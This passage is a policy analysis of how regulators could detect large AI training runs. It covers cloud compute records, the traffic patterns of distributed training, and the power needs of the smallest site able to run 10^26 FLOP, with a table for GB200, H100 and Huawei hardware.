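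These settings would flag a lot of legitimate work. About 390 H100s can do 10^24 operations in 30 days at their rated peak, so running a popular chatbot could count as potential training. Completing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1,070 H100s at peak, and any customer using that many on such jobs would face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. The second step also starts from a single customer's identity, so it relies on the identity checks to connect accounts under different names.

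Jobs that run in sequence are easy to add up once providers share their records. For parallel jobs, the method relies on the data the sites exchange. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers. If the sites synchronised every 500 steps, at the 5.8 seconds per step that Apertus achieved, each would send 140 GB about every 48 minutes. That is an average of 390 megabits per second, or about 375 TB over 90 days. An ordinary online service might send as much, but training traffic would come at regular intervals, and a training job normally doesn't need to exchange data with anything outside those sites.

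Seferis and Fist identify one case where the method would fail: training that needs almost no communication. A developer might train the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but when Seferis and Fist wrote, nobody knew whether it would work at the frontier. They suggest that regulators watch for such advances, because regulators might then need to use security features in the chips to verify workloads.

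The conclusion that detection is likely feasible applies to rented chips. In a developer's own data centres, a verifier would need independent records, for example from network taps.

### The smallest site that matters

The size of site a verifier needs to find depends on the hardware. The table gives the number of chips and the power needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The GB200 figures use Meta's planned power per chip. The H100 figures use the power per chip of xAI's Atlanta cluster, and the Huawei figures use Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. For the H100 and Huawei rows, the calculation assumes 34% utilisation and adds 20–40% for cooling and other losses, the range Epoch AI uses by default.

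| Hardware | Chips | Computing equipment | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200s sustaining 10^15 FLOP per second | 12,900 | 22 MW | 25 MW |
| H100s | 38,000 | 57 MW | 69–80 MW |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 50,000 | 80 MW | 96–112 MW |

With recent NVIDIA chips, the site would be far below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI warns that its coverage becomes patchy, and also below the 50–100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists begins its analysis. The Huawei site would be easier to find because its chips use more power for the same work. Newer chips do more operations per joule, so the smallest site that matters will need less and less power unless the threshold rises.

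Some larger groups of chips are also hard to see. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own accelerators without obvious cooling fans outside. xAI's Atlanta cluster has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips in a building it shares with other companies, so the cooling equipment doesn't reveal xAI's share. The public knows about the cluster because a journalist found documents submitted to a local development authority.

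At 34% utilisation, the Atlanta cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 300 days, well within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a training run. A developer that took the full 18 months would need only about 6,300 H100s, which use less than 10 MW. Splitting the run among several sites would make each site smaller still.

Utilities and permit offices have records of sites too small for satellite surveys to pick out. A verifier with legal access to those records could list every customer that uses more than a few megawatts and ask what each one does. It would have to rule out many factories and ordinary data centres, and it would also need generator permits, because some sites, like the one in Memphis, generate some of their own power. The search would be harder for runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because 1,290 GB200s could complete one in 90 days with about 2.5 MW, less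 than one of the 60 main switchboards at Meta's site can supply.
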